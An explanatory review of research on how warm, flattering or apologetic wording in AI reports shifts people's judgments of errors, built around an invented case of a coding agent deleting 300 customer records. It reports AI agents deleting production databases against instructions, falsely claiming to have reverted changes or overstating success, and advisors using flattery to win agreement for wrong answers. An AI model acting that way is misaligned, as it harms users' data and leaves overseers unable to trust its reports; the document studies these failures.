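# How Warm and Apologetic Language in AI Outputs Affects Human Judgments of Error Severity

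## What people judge when they grade an AI error

People who check the work of AI models often learn of a mistake from text the model wrote. That text may be friendly, neutral or apologetic, and its tone can change how people respond to the same mistake. Tone here means the text's emotional and social manner, as distinct from the facts it states and the actions it reports. Research on this effect comes from social psychology, human-computer interaction, and studies of persuasion and of how companies recover after failing a customer.

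Warmth here means signs of friendliness and goodwill, such as praise, encouragement, emojis and offers of help. Contrition means expressed regret for a failure. Severity means how bad people judge an error to be, based on the harm it caused or could cause. Researchers have more often measured other responses, such as whether people accept a wrong answer, which of two answers they prefer, or how mild a penalty they choose. The evidence that tone changes those responses is stronger than the evidence that it changes severity ratings.

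### One deletion, three reports

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs code on its own, to clear old test accounts out of a customer database. The agent writes too broad a filter and deletes 300 real customer records along with the test accounts. Its report could take any of these forms:

| Wording | Report |
|---|---|
| Neutral | The test accounts are gone. I also deleted 300 live customer records, because my filter matched every account without a phone number. I have not restored them. |
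| Warm | Great idea to tidy this up! 🎉 The test accounts are gone. I also deleted 300 live customer records, because my filter matched every account without a phone number. I have not restored them. Always happy to help with whatever comes next! |
| Contrite | I am so sorry. The test accounts are gone, but I also deleted 300 live customer records, because my filter matched every account without a phone number. I have not restored them. I feel terrible about this and deeply regret it. |

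Every version gives the number of records, the cause, and the fact that the records are still missing. Any two versions of the output form a matched pair, with the same facts and the same error but a different tone.

The example is invented, but similar cases have happened. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, and then wrote a confession, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Nine months earlier, an agent made by the company Replit had deleted a live database and apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part", as Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*. Cases like these can't show the effect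 of tone because they combine heavy contrition with heavy damage, so the example uses three invented reports of one deletion.

### Four steps in a grade

Grading an error involves noticing it, estimating its harm, assigning blame for it, and choosing a grade or some other response. The division between harm and blame follows *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014), which separates judgments about events from judgments about agents. For example, a person can think a broken window is bad without blaming anyone for it.

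**Noticing.** In the warm report, the deletion sits between a compliment and a cheerful offer, so a hurried reader may take in the good news and miss it. Some errors are also harder to notice than others. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark whether model outputs contained each of ten types of error. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the crowdworkers reached 0.94 on whether an output refused the request but only 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors, which take work to check. The researchers then had models write in an assertive or a cautious manner. Measured against the researchers' own careful annotations, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive texts. The study varied assertiveness rather than warmth, so it shows only that the manner of writing can affect whether readers notice errors.

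**Estimating harm.** In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) graded 547 incidents with coding agents on a five-point severity scale that combines the damage with the effort needed to undo it. A 5 means immediate, irreversible harm, such as the loss of 3,000 lines of working code. A 4 means severe damage that takes a lot of manual work to reverse, and a 1 means a trivial style issue. They rated 326 incidents 4 or 5. On this scale, the 300 records would probably get a 5 if the company has no backup and a lower score if it has one.

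None of the three reports mentions a backup, so readers may guess from the tone whether one exists, even though tone has no bearing on that. A breezy report suggests a small loss and a distraught one suggests a disaster, so contrite language might raise severity ratings when one would expect it to lower them.

**Assigning blame.** Malle and colleagues propose that an observer notices that an event broke a norm, decides whether an agent caused it, and then asks whether the agent did so on purpose. If so, the observer weighs the agent's reasons. If not, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether it could have. In the deletion example, the agent caused the deletion, apparently by accident, and could have counted the matching accounts before deleting any.

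The contrite report adds no facts on any of these points, though "I feel terrible" encourages the reader to assume an accident. That assumption matters a good deal with AI systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) distinguishes mistakes, in which a system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A system could express regret in either case, so a reviewer needs the agent's logs to tell which happened.

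**Choosing a grade.** A rater is someone paid or asked to score or compare model outputs. A rater can notice the deletion, think it very harmful, hold the agent responsible, and still give the report three points out of five instead of two because it was gracious. This is leniency, which means giving a recognised error a milder grade without judging it any less severe.

In practice, grades do not reliably reflect errors. Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers score outputs for overall quality and a separate group mark the errors in the same outputs, then estimated how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered it much less. Because the scorers did not mark errors themselves, the study does not show whether they noticed the factual errors and forgave them or never noticed them.

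People may not take the steps in order, either. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) reviews theories in which an early sense that an outcome or a person is bad influences later judgments about cause and intent. Hosking and colleagues saw something similar when they mixed in answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked these answers as less factual, although an irrelevant answer can still be factual. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression had spread to the ratings of factuality. The favourable version of this is the halo effect, in which one good impression spreads to judgments of unrelated qualities.

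The steps also affect one another. In experiments that Guglielmo describes, people judged how wrong an act was by what the person believed and wanted, but they also blamed the person more when harm followed. So if a cheerful report made the deletion look smaller, blame would probably fall too, even if readers had not changed their minds about who was responsible. A study that measures only blame cannot show whether the report changed how serious the error looked or who readers held responsible.

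### Contrition, disclosure, explanation and repair

Most apologies contain more than regret. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, list twelve components and illustrate them with a waiter who spills coffee on a customer's book. The waiter says sorry, admits carelessness, names the damage, explains that a phone was the distraction, promises to put the phone away, offers a new book, and then actually replaces it. Only some of this is tone. For grading an error, four parts need separate treatment:

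- Contrition expresses regret: "I deeply regret it."
- Disclosure states what happened and what it damaged: "I also deleted 300 live customer records."
- Explanation gives the cause: "my filter matched every account without a phone number."
- Repair undoes the damage, for example by restoring the records from a backup.

Repair reduces the actual harm from an error. If the agent restores all 300 records within ten minutes, the company loses less, so a reviewer can correctly give the error a lower severity score. A friendly phrase such as "happy to help with whatever comes next" does not reduce the harm, so it counts as warmth rather than repair.

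Disclosure and explanation help a reviewer in ways that contrition alone does not. Disclosure doesn't restore a lost record, but it shows the reviewer where to look and can stop the harm from growing. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that set up an oversized cloud database without warning the developer about the cost. The developer found out six months later, from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. With an explanation, a reviewer who learns that the filter caught accounts without phone numbers can check whether the agent used the same filter elsewhere and judge how easily it might have avoided the error.

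Statements about disclosure and repair earn this credit only if they are true. In another of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, an agent changed a configuration file against explicit instructions and then falsely reported that it had reversed the change. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports against records of what the agents had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate set of such claims, which agents admitted after users challenged them, overstated success was by far the most common type. Reviewers should check the database before they lower a severity score because an agent wrote "I have restored the records."

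Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016), in *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*, presented six components of an apology singly and in combination. People found apologies with more components more effective, and some components mattered more than others. These ratings measured the effectiveness of the apology, not the severity of the error. Still, researchers who compare a full apology with silence cannot attribute the result to regret, since the apology may also have contained an admission, a reason and an offer to put things right.

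### When a response to tone is a bias

Whether a rater is wrong to respond to tone depends on the question the rater is answering. When the facts are held fixed, as in a matched pair, tone should affect the score only if the wording bears on that question. The deletion did the same harm in all three reports, so if raters are asked how much harm it did, any systematic difference between the reports' scores is a bias. If raters are asked how good each report is as a message to a customer, the correct scores may well differ.

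The manner of a message can itself be a fault. The error types that Hosking and colleagues gave their crowdworkers included text "likely to cause offence", so a rater who marks down an insulting report under that heading is following instructions. Too much warmth can also be a fault. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, lists over-positivity toward the user as a type of failure. Raters can legitimately mark down the message for either fault, but letting that judgment change their score for the deletion is a bias.

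The harder case is admission as evidence. An agent that reports its own deletions is safer to keep using than one that hides them, so a reviewer who has to judge the risk of the whole system has good reason to care about the difference. How much an apology adds depends on how often the agent would apologise anyway:

$$\frac{P(\text{apology} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{apology} \mid \text{no error})}$$

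An apology carries almost no information if a chatbot is about as likely to apologise without grounds as with them. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that this is roughly true of chatbots, which tend to apologise whenever a user complains. In one of their examples, a user opened a conversation by writing that an earlier answer had cost them $130. Microsoft's Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" before it had learned what the answer was about. They suggest that apologies would be more informative if a chatbot apologised more heavily for more serious errors and declined to apologise when it had made none.

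With the right training, a model's admissions can be informative. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to produce a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed and whether it followed them. It does not need to express regret. A separate scorer rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer. Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI calls this work a small-scale proof of concept.

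By contrast, how apologetic a model sounds partly reflects how its developer wanted it to sound. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants for its Claude models, asks for ownership of mistakes without "excessive anxiety, self-flagellation, perfectionism, or scrupulosity". Another developer might train for profuse apology. Two agents could then delete the same 300 records and report it in different tones, mostly because they were trained differently.

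### Who does the grading

Ordinary users grade errors constantly, mostly without a scale, by accepting the work, complaining, or no longer using the product. Because the error hurt them, their estimate of the harm is hard to separate from their annoyance. In the admitted cases that Yang and colleagues followed, users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions.

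Incident reviewers work after the fact, often from someone else's account. Al Hasan and Biswas's annotators read public complaints users had filed on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They could therefore pick up on a user's angry or patient tone as well as anything the agent had written.

Red-teamers probe a model to find failures before others do. Shah and colleagues recommend giving them advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the model's defences. Red-teamers are already looking for failures, so they should notice them more easily. They may find it harder to estimate the harm, because a good test causes no damage and they have to imagine what the same failure would do in real use.

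Raters who compare outputs for training have the most direct influence on how later models write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a model that can follow users' requests and collect preference data, which are records of which of two or more outputs raters preferred. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjust the original model to score well with the reward model (Lambert, 2025). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this stage of training as largely about style, so developers want these raters to consider tone, among other things.

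The trouble is how little of the rater's judgment survives. In the standard formulation, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states compactly, the reward model gives each output $y$ a score $r(x, y)$ for a request $x$, and the probability that a rater prefers output 1 to output 2 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

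where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Now suppose a rater sees the neutral and the contrite report and picks the contrite one. Perhaps the rater skimmed past the deletion, or thought it less harmful, or blamed the agent less. Or perhaps the rater judged the two deletions exactly alike and liked the kinder message. The preference data hold the same entry in every case, and if enough raters choose the same way, the reward model learns to score contrite wording higher.

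## How a friendly impression spreads to other judgments

Nisbett and Wilson's *The Halo Effect* (1977) describes a weak and a strong version of the effect. In the weak version, a good impression fills gaps in what people know, as when voters assume that a politician who seems friendly is also honest. In the strong version, the impression changes how people judge things they can see for themselves.

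Either version could affect how someone grades the deletion of 300 customer records. Under the weak version, readers of the warm report might assume that a backup exists. Under the strong version, they might read the number of lost records in the report and still think the loss less serious because the agent was friendly.

### One lecturer, two manners

Nisbett and Wilson tested the strong version on 118 psychology students at the University of Michigan. The students watched a seven-minute video interview with a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with a heavy accent. Half saw him act warmly and half saw him act coldly. The warm lecturer said he enjoyed class discussion and set papers that students seemed to like. The cold one allowed little discussion and gave weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading.

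The students then rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, his mannerisms and his accent. On an eight-point scale, liking averaged 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, while the great majority of the cold group found it irritating.

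To check whether he had simply smiled more when playing the warm part, Nisbett and Wilson showed the videos without sound to another 34 students. These students' ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the two versions, so what he said had changed how people felt about his looks. The accent result is a little less secure, because a silent video can't rule out that he also spoke with a softer accent in the warm version.

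The students did not know that this had happened. When Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of the original group whether liking the lecturer had affected their other ratings, most said that it had not. One insisted, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance." Another 56 students answered the reverse question, whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said that his irritating qualities had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike had made those qualities seem irritating.

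If raters of AI outputs are like these students, asking them whether tone affected their scores is of little use. A rater who disliked a curt report might sincerely blame the deletion instead.

The experiment is weaker evidence about error severity, for two reasons. First, the students rated how appealing or irritating an accent was, which is a matter of taste, rather than how strong it was. A severity rating depends partly on taste and partly on fact. People can disagree about whether losing 300 records deserves a 4 or a 5, but the number of records limits how far a good impression can move the score. Second, the two videos were not a matched pair in the sense used here. The cold lecturer differed in his teaching policies as well as his manner, and a student could reasonably dislike him for the quizzes. The experiment therefore shows that liking spreads to other judgments, but not how much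 liking a friendly tone would produce by itself.

Outside experiments, it is hard to tell whether a halo effect has occurred. Suppose raters give the friendliest of several AI models the highest scores for accuracy. The raters may be biased, or the model may really be more accurate, because a developer that trained it to write considerate reports may also have trained it to do careful work. *Nature and consequences of halo error*, a critical review of research on ratings, finds that studies had not separated these true and illusory parts of the halo. It calls the main elements of the traditional definition, including the assumption that halo is an error by the rater, "either wrong or problematic", and recommends that applied researchers stop using measures of halo as an outcome. Matched pairs avoid this problem because both versions describe work of the same quality.

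### Smiling and suspected cheating

The lecturer had done nothing wrong. The closest evidence on friendly impressions of someone who may have done wrong comes from *Why Smiles Generate Leniency* (Lafrance and Hecht, 1995). In that study, 136 college students played members of a disciplinary panel and judged a student accused of cheating. Each participant received a file with a letter from the committee's chair, a summary of the evidence, the accused student's academic record and a colour photograph, according to OnlineStatBook's *Experimental Design*. The photograph showed a young woman with a neutral expression or a felt, false or miserable smile, and 34 participants saw each expression. All participants then answered five questions about how likely she was to be guilty and how severe her punishment should be.

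Participants treated the smiling student more leniently but did not see her as less guilty. The type of smile made no significant difference. LaFrance and Hecht considered whether participants were lenient because they found her likable, submissive or diplomatic, among other explanations, but the best explanation was that they found her trustworthy. LaFrance had described a similar result in the Los Angeles Times article *Smile and the Jury Smiles With You*. Most of the 125 people in that account found the student guilty, but those who saw her smiling generally wanted a milder punishment than expulsion. She said a repeat of the test gave the same result.

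Of the four steps in a grade, the smile clearly changed the last, choosing a response. It probably didn't change noticing, since every file set out the accusation and the evidence. Its effect on the steps in between is harder to determine. The harm estimate might have changed, but the published summary does not report how serious participants thought the cheating was. Blame might have changed too, since someone can be certain that a student cheated and still hold her less responsible, perhaps thinking that a trustworthy-looking person must have been under unusual pressure. Trust could also have affected only the choice of response, if participants thought that a warning would be enough to stop her doing it again.

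Even the finding on guilt needs some care. OnlineStatBook reports that the researchers combined all five questions into a single "leniency score", which mixes a judgment of fact with a choice of punishment, so the claim about guilt depends on a separate analysis of the guilt questions. The study was also fairly small, with 102 participants who saw a smile and 34 who did not. A difference in perceived guilt would have to be more than half a standard deviation to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, so the study could easily have missed a modest drop.

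The smile study is good evidence that a pleasant manner can lead to a milder penalty without convincing people that the person is innocent. It doesn't show whether raters who were lenient with a friendly AI agent would also think its error less harmful.

### Liking matters more when people think less

The participants were only pretending to be a disciplinary panel, and nobody's degree depended on their answers. Persuasion research suggests that this lack of real consequences matters. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*, proposed that people evaluate a message either systematically, by working through its arguments, or heuristically, by saving effort with a simple rule such as "people generally agree with people they like". She argued that people process systematically when it is important to be right, and gave the example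 of jurors, whose opinions have consequences for others.

Chaiken had undergraduates read an interview with a university administrator who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to a trimester system. Three things varied:

- **Likability.** The administrator called undergraduates responsible and mature, or irresponsible and immature.
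- **Arguments.** The interview gave six arguments for the proposal, or only two.
- **Involvement.** The reader expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, or a different one.

Students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than after reading two, and the administrator's likability had no effect. The other students were influenced by likability but not by the number of arguments. A second experiment compared one argument from a likable speaker with five from an unlikable one. Less involved students were more persuaded by the likable speaker's single argument, while more involved students were slightly more persuaded by the unlikable speaker's five.

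Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) add that people must be able, not just willing, to think carefully. Someone without enough time or knowledge relies on easily noticed cues, such as the speaker's credentials. Many raters fit this description. A crowdworker who has two minutes for each comparison and doesn't read code can judge the tone of a coding agent's report but not the agent's database filter. The engineer who has to restore the records has the knowledge and a strong reason to use it. On Chaiken's account, a friendly tone should influence the crowdworker more than the engineer.

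Theorists disagree about why this happens. *Central and Peripheral Routes* draws a distinction much like Chaiken's under different names. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) credit these two-process models with explaining why the same feature of a speaker matters only in some circumstances, but they propose a single process instead. In this view, the speaker's likability and arguments both serve as evidence, and people with little time use whichever is easier to take in. If that is right, an error report whose first line said plainly that 300 customer records were gone would let even a hurried reader use that fact as easily as the tone.

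More recent evidence from AI systems fits Chaiken's claim but doesn't test it directly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an advisor, usually a language model, that argued for a right or a wrong answer. Flattery was the advisor strategy most strongly associated with success in persuading people. People with a high "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, resisted best.

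Chaiken's likable administrator also flattered his readers, by praising undergraduates to undergraduates. But Chaiken decided who read the flattering version, whereas the advisors in the newer experiments flattered some people more than others. An advisor may say "great point" more often to someone who is already starting to agree. People who enjoy thinking may also have been harder to persuade by any means, so their resistance doesn't show that flattery worked less well on them.

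The same experiments show that good performance can make people like an assistant more. In the first experiment, people learned after each conversation whether their final answer was right. They rated an assistant that had mostly been wrong as less likable than one that had been accurate. So if users of a real product say they like an AI model and also accept its answers, the liking may not be why they accept them, because both may result from the model's good record.

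Persuasion results are not severity results. Chaiken measured whether people came to agree with a proposal. The closest equivalent in grading is whether a reader accepts an agent's claim that all is well, which belongs to the noticing step. A careless reader who accepts that claim will give a lenient grade without having judged the error.

### Warmth and competence

In the examples so far, a friendly manner has led to more favourable judgments in general, but there is reason to think it sometimes leads to less favourable ones. JoVE's *Competent and Warm?* summarises the stereotype content model of Fiske, Cuddy, Glick and Xu, in which people judge groups on warmth and competence. Warmth in this model means good intentions, or whether the group is likely to help or to harm. Competence is the ability to act on those intentions. People infer this warmth, and the friendly signs in a text are only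 one thing that might lead them to infer it.

Readers are less likely to blame an agent for deliberate harm if it seems to mean well. But if it also seems incompetent, they will expect it to make similar mistakes again. A report that made an agent seem kinder and less capable could therefore reduce blame while making a reviewer more worried about using the agent again.

The model allows for such mixed impressions, as in the familiar stereotype of older people as kind but not very capable. But this stereotype doesn't show that acting warm makes someone look less competent, and research on smiling suggests the opposite. OnlineStatBook reports that people judge a smiling person to be more competent, pleasant and sincere than an unsmiling one, which is an ordinary halo effect.

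Context probably determines whether a friendly tone makes readers' judgments more favorable or harsher. A party emoji may do no harm at the top of a message about a finished task, but in a message about 300 deleted customer records it could suggest that the agent has not understood what it did. A reader who thinks so may grade that message more harshly than the neutral version. A study of tone should therefore test for effects in both directions and measure judgments of good intentions and ability separately.

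Textbooks often suggest that warmth is the more powerful of the two dimensions. That idea goes back to a 1946 experiment by Solomon Asch, in which people heard a list of adjectives describing someone and then gave their impression of the person. Replacing "warm" with "cold" in the list changed the overall impression. Kelley (1950) pointed out that a halo effect does not fully explain this, because the change affected how people judged some qualities but not others.

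Later work has supported the basic contrast between warm and cold descriptions better than the larger claim that people rely more on warmth when the setting is remote or abstract. People often form a generally positive view of someone described as warm and a generally negative view of someone described as cold. Heider, Scherer and colleagues repeated an experiment in which this difference had been larger when participants believed that the information was psychologically distant, meaning remote from their own here and now. Across eight sites, the effect of distance was 0.10 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero, so there is little support for the larger claim.

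A 2014 replication by Nauts and colleagues, also titled *Forming Impressions of Personality*, tested whether warmth counts for more than competence in Asch's studies and found no evidence that it does. The weight people gave to warmth depended heavily on the context, and competence mattered at least as much. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, a record of attempts to replicate Asch's work, lists this attempt as failed and two others as mixed. In one of the mixed results, qualities that came first had slightly more influence on the overall impression. If the same holds for whole messages, a compliment in the opening line would count for a little more than the same compliment at the end.

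The evidence that warmth has a special influence on judgments is weak, which is mildly reassuring for people who grade AI errors. A coding agent's job is to do technical work correctly, so competence ought to weigh heavily, and a data loss is substantial evidence about its competence.

### Politeness to computers

The lecturer, the accused student and the university administrator were all people. A friendly machine may not have the same effect, though for about thirty years the usual view was that it does. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves at Stanford University argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even when they know that computers have no feelings. Researchers call this idea "computers are social actors".

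The best-known evidence that a friendly impression spreads to other judgments concerns politeness. Most diners judge a meal more kindly when the chef asks about it than when a friend does. In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass et al. (1999) tested whether people show computers the same courtesy. Thirty people worked with a text-based computer, then evaluated its performance either on that computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave it higher ratings, and their ratings varied less from person to person. A second study of 30 people, using computers that spoke, had the same result.

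According to an account of this research in Communications of the ACM, the participants were experienced computer users who firmly denied being polite, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students denied the halo effect. In other experiments it describes, people responded as positively to flattery from a computer as to praise they knew was sincere. In another, people thought less of a telephone system that blamed them when it misheard than of one that blamed noise on the line. That experiment is close to error grading because the system made the same kind of mistake each time and only its explanation changed, but it measured what people thought of the system rather than how bad they thought the mishearing was.

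The politeness result has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, closely repeated the text-based experiment with 132 participants. They learned 20 facts about American culture from a desktop computer and then took a quiz on it. Everyone saw the same score, 8 out of 12, along with on-screen praise for the computer's own teaching, so that the polite response was obvious. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room.

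| | Participants in this comparison | Rated on the same computer | Rated on a different computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 20 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Heyselaar | 132 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it. If so, people might still treat chatbots politely for a while. But the study tested only one old technology, so it can't show that novelty made the difference. A simpler possibility is that the original effect was never that large. With ten people in each group, a striking difference can arise by chance.

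Heyselaar's third possible explanation is that people today are used to devices that share data over the internet, so participants may have assumed the first computer had access to what they typed into the second and been polite to both. The scores fit this explanation, since the rating on the different computer rose to the level of the original same-computer group. But they would also fit if this sample liked the tutor more.

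Other tests of the theory have mostly failed to support it as well. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?* lists one replication, a 2020 experiment with robots by Leichtmann and Nitsch, and records it as failed. Some earlier studies had compared computers with people directly, which the original politeness experiment did not do. In Aharoni and Fridlund (2006), participants worked harder to make a good impression on a supposedly human interviewer than on a computer one. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, used a text conversation in the laboratory to challenge the view that people treat computers and people alike.

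The failed replications have limited bearing on the grading of AI errors because they tested people's politeness towards a machine, rather than the effect of a machine's politeness on people. They are relevant when an AI model asks a user directly, "How did I do?", and the user may want to spare its feelings. A paid rater usually enters scores in a separate form, which is more like using the computer in the next room, where people gave franker answers even in the original study. For that rater, what matters is whether the output's friendly wording creates a good impression, which the desktop experiments did not test because they did not vary the computer's tone.

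*Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reports such a split in research on current systems. People become less polite over a conversation with an AI, faster than they do with another person, and take a more direct and commanding tone. Yet they still judge polite systems to be more trustworthy. Trustworthiness also best explained the lenient treatment of the smiling student, so a chatbot's politeness could plausibly lead users to judge its errors more mildly, even if they feel no need to be polite in return.

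Researchers who study language models often expect people to respond more socially to these models than to older machines. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply because chatbots are new and give richer social signals than a desktop computer. The prediction is reasonable, but the paper presents it as a starting assumption, not a result.

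Expectations can also produce a friendly impression before the AI has written anything. Pat Pataranutaporn of the M.I.T. Media Lab told Scientific American about an experiment in which everyone used the same AI program. Those who expected it to be caring reported a better experience than those who expected it to have bad intentions. This may be partly because people who expect kindness write more kindly and get kinder replies. An experiment on tone can prevent this by showing everyone the same text, but participants will still bring their own expectations of AI.

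## Whether readers notice errors in friendly answers

Raters can't grade the severity of an error they don't notice. A friendly tone could therefore make an AI model look safer than it is by causing raters to miss more errors, even if it doesn't change how severely they judge the ones they notice.

Researchers can't directly observe whether people notice an error, so they show people a mixture of right and wrong AI answers and count how many of the wrong ones they accept. They call accepting a wrong answer overreliance. This isn't quite the same as missing an error, because people may suspect that an answer is wrong and still accept it for want of a better one. The experiments also involve errors that the text does not disclose, which makes them closer to a case in which an agent writes "I have restored the records" when it hasn't. The warm report in the deletion example did mention the 300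 lost records, so a reader could miss them only by skimming.

### Right and wrong answers from a warm chatbot

The most direct test of warmth, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), used matched pairs. Its 199 participants each got six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already shown. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong, randomly assigned to the questions. The researchers picked questions with a wrong answer that was easy to mistake for the right one. One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer is bottlenose dolphins, but a later study of Asian elephants is more famous, so the chatbot's wrong answer was elephants.

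Some participants used a neutral chatbot throughout and the rest used a warm one. The researchers had the chatbot rewrite the neutral answers to make the warm ones, so the facts stayed the same. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. After each question, they had to say which option the chatbot had chosen, as a check that they had read its answer.

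The researchers then estimated the effect of warmth with statistical models that allowed for differences between people and between questions:

| Outcome | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | 0.72 | 2.05 | .030 |
| Agreeing with a correct answer | 0.66 | 1.93 | .057 |
| Agreeing with any answer | 0.47 | 1.60 | .077 |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.75 | .347 |

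The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Adding 0.72 to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds themselves by

$$e^{0.72} \approx 2.05$$

Doubling the odds of accepting a wrong answer less than doubles the chance. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. The estimate is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio of roughly 1.1 to 3.9, so the effect could be slight or very large.

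Warmth made people accept more wrong answers without clearly reducing the number they got right. Each question had four options, so some of the people who agreed with the warm chatbot might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. The estimate of warmth's effect on accuracy is also imprecise and doesn't rule out a substantial loss.

Yazan and colleagues had predicted that warmth would raise agreement with the chatbot's answers in general, but the effect across all answers was not statistically significant. They also tested whether warmth affected accuracy and several kinds of fact-checking, and agreement with wrong answers was the only outcome with a p-value below .05. One such result among that many tests is suggestive but needs replication.

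### Hidden errors or a general readiness to agree

The results suggest that people were readier to agree with the warm chatbot whether it was right or wrong. According to the paper's highlights, warmth works "by increasing agreement with incorrect chatbot answers", which makes it sound as if warmth hides errors. If it did, it should raise acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones, but the two estimates, 0.72 and 0.66, are almost the same. Their p-values fall on either side of .05, but the gap between the estimates is much smaller than the standard error of either.

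The difference matters for anyone grading outputs. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that raters accept 80% of a neutral model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and that a warm tone doubles the odds of acceptance for both, raising the rates to 89% and 57%. If 90 answers in every 100 are right, the raters accept about eight more right answers and two more wrong ones, so they judge more answers correctly overall. If only 50 are right, they accept about four more right answers and nine more wrong ones. In both cases, raters accept more wrong answers without rating their severity, but the net harm depends on how common errors are.

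Warmth doesn't seem to have worked by discouraging people from checking. It had no significant effect on whether they questioned the chatbot, opened another AI tool or visited a non-AI website. These estimates are very imprecise because checking depended mostly on personal habit. For example, 82 participants opened a non-AI website for every question and 63 never opened one.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth mattered later, when people had found sources that disagreed and had to pick one. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't record what people read on the pages they opened, so they couldn't tell who had found a disagreement. They also call the influence subconscious. When they asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth, and four of those held it against the chatbot. One complained that it was "frequently incorrect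 despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". That the other 192 didn't mention warmth is weak evidence either way, given how badly Nisbett and Wilson's students explained their own ratings.

### Praise, agreement and friendly manners

The friendly opening "Amazing question!" also compliments the user. Every warm answer combined praise, emojis and an offer of help, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

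Praise may be one reason readers miss errors in friendly answers. Jones and colleagues studied conversations in which AI advisors argued for right and wrong answers to reasoning questions, and used a language model to label the strategies in each conversation. When an advisor disagreed with a participant, the odds that the participant changed their mind were 1.55 times as high if the advisor used flattery, or 1.83 times as high after controlling for the other strategies.

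The researchers also analyzed the advisor's first message alone, controlling for whether the participant had opened with a question, a statement or a disagreement. The odds of success were 2.49 times as high when that first message contained flattery. This makes it less likely that flattery was only a reaction to agreement, but something else in the participant's opening message could have prompted both the compliment and the change of mind. The researchers say that settling the matter would require an experiment that assigns flattery at random.

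Other considerate phrases had no such advantage. Advisors who acknowledged the participant's view, with words like "I get why you'd think that, but...", were less likely to succeed, although this link disappeared when the researchers considered all the strategies together. A model could also be persuasive without much flattery. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5, and persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question.

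A chatbot can also please users by taking their side, which is easy to confuse with a friendly tone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They had 804 people read about a personal conflict in which most human judges thought the narrator was in the wrong, and then read an AI reply. The reply either affirmed the narrator's actions or did not, and its style was either human-like or machine-like.

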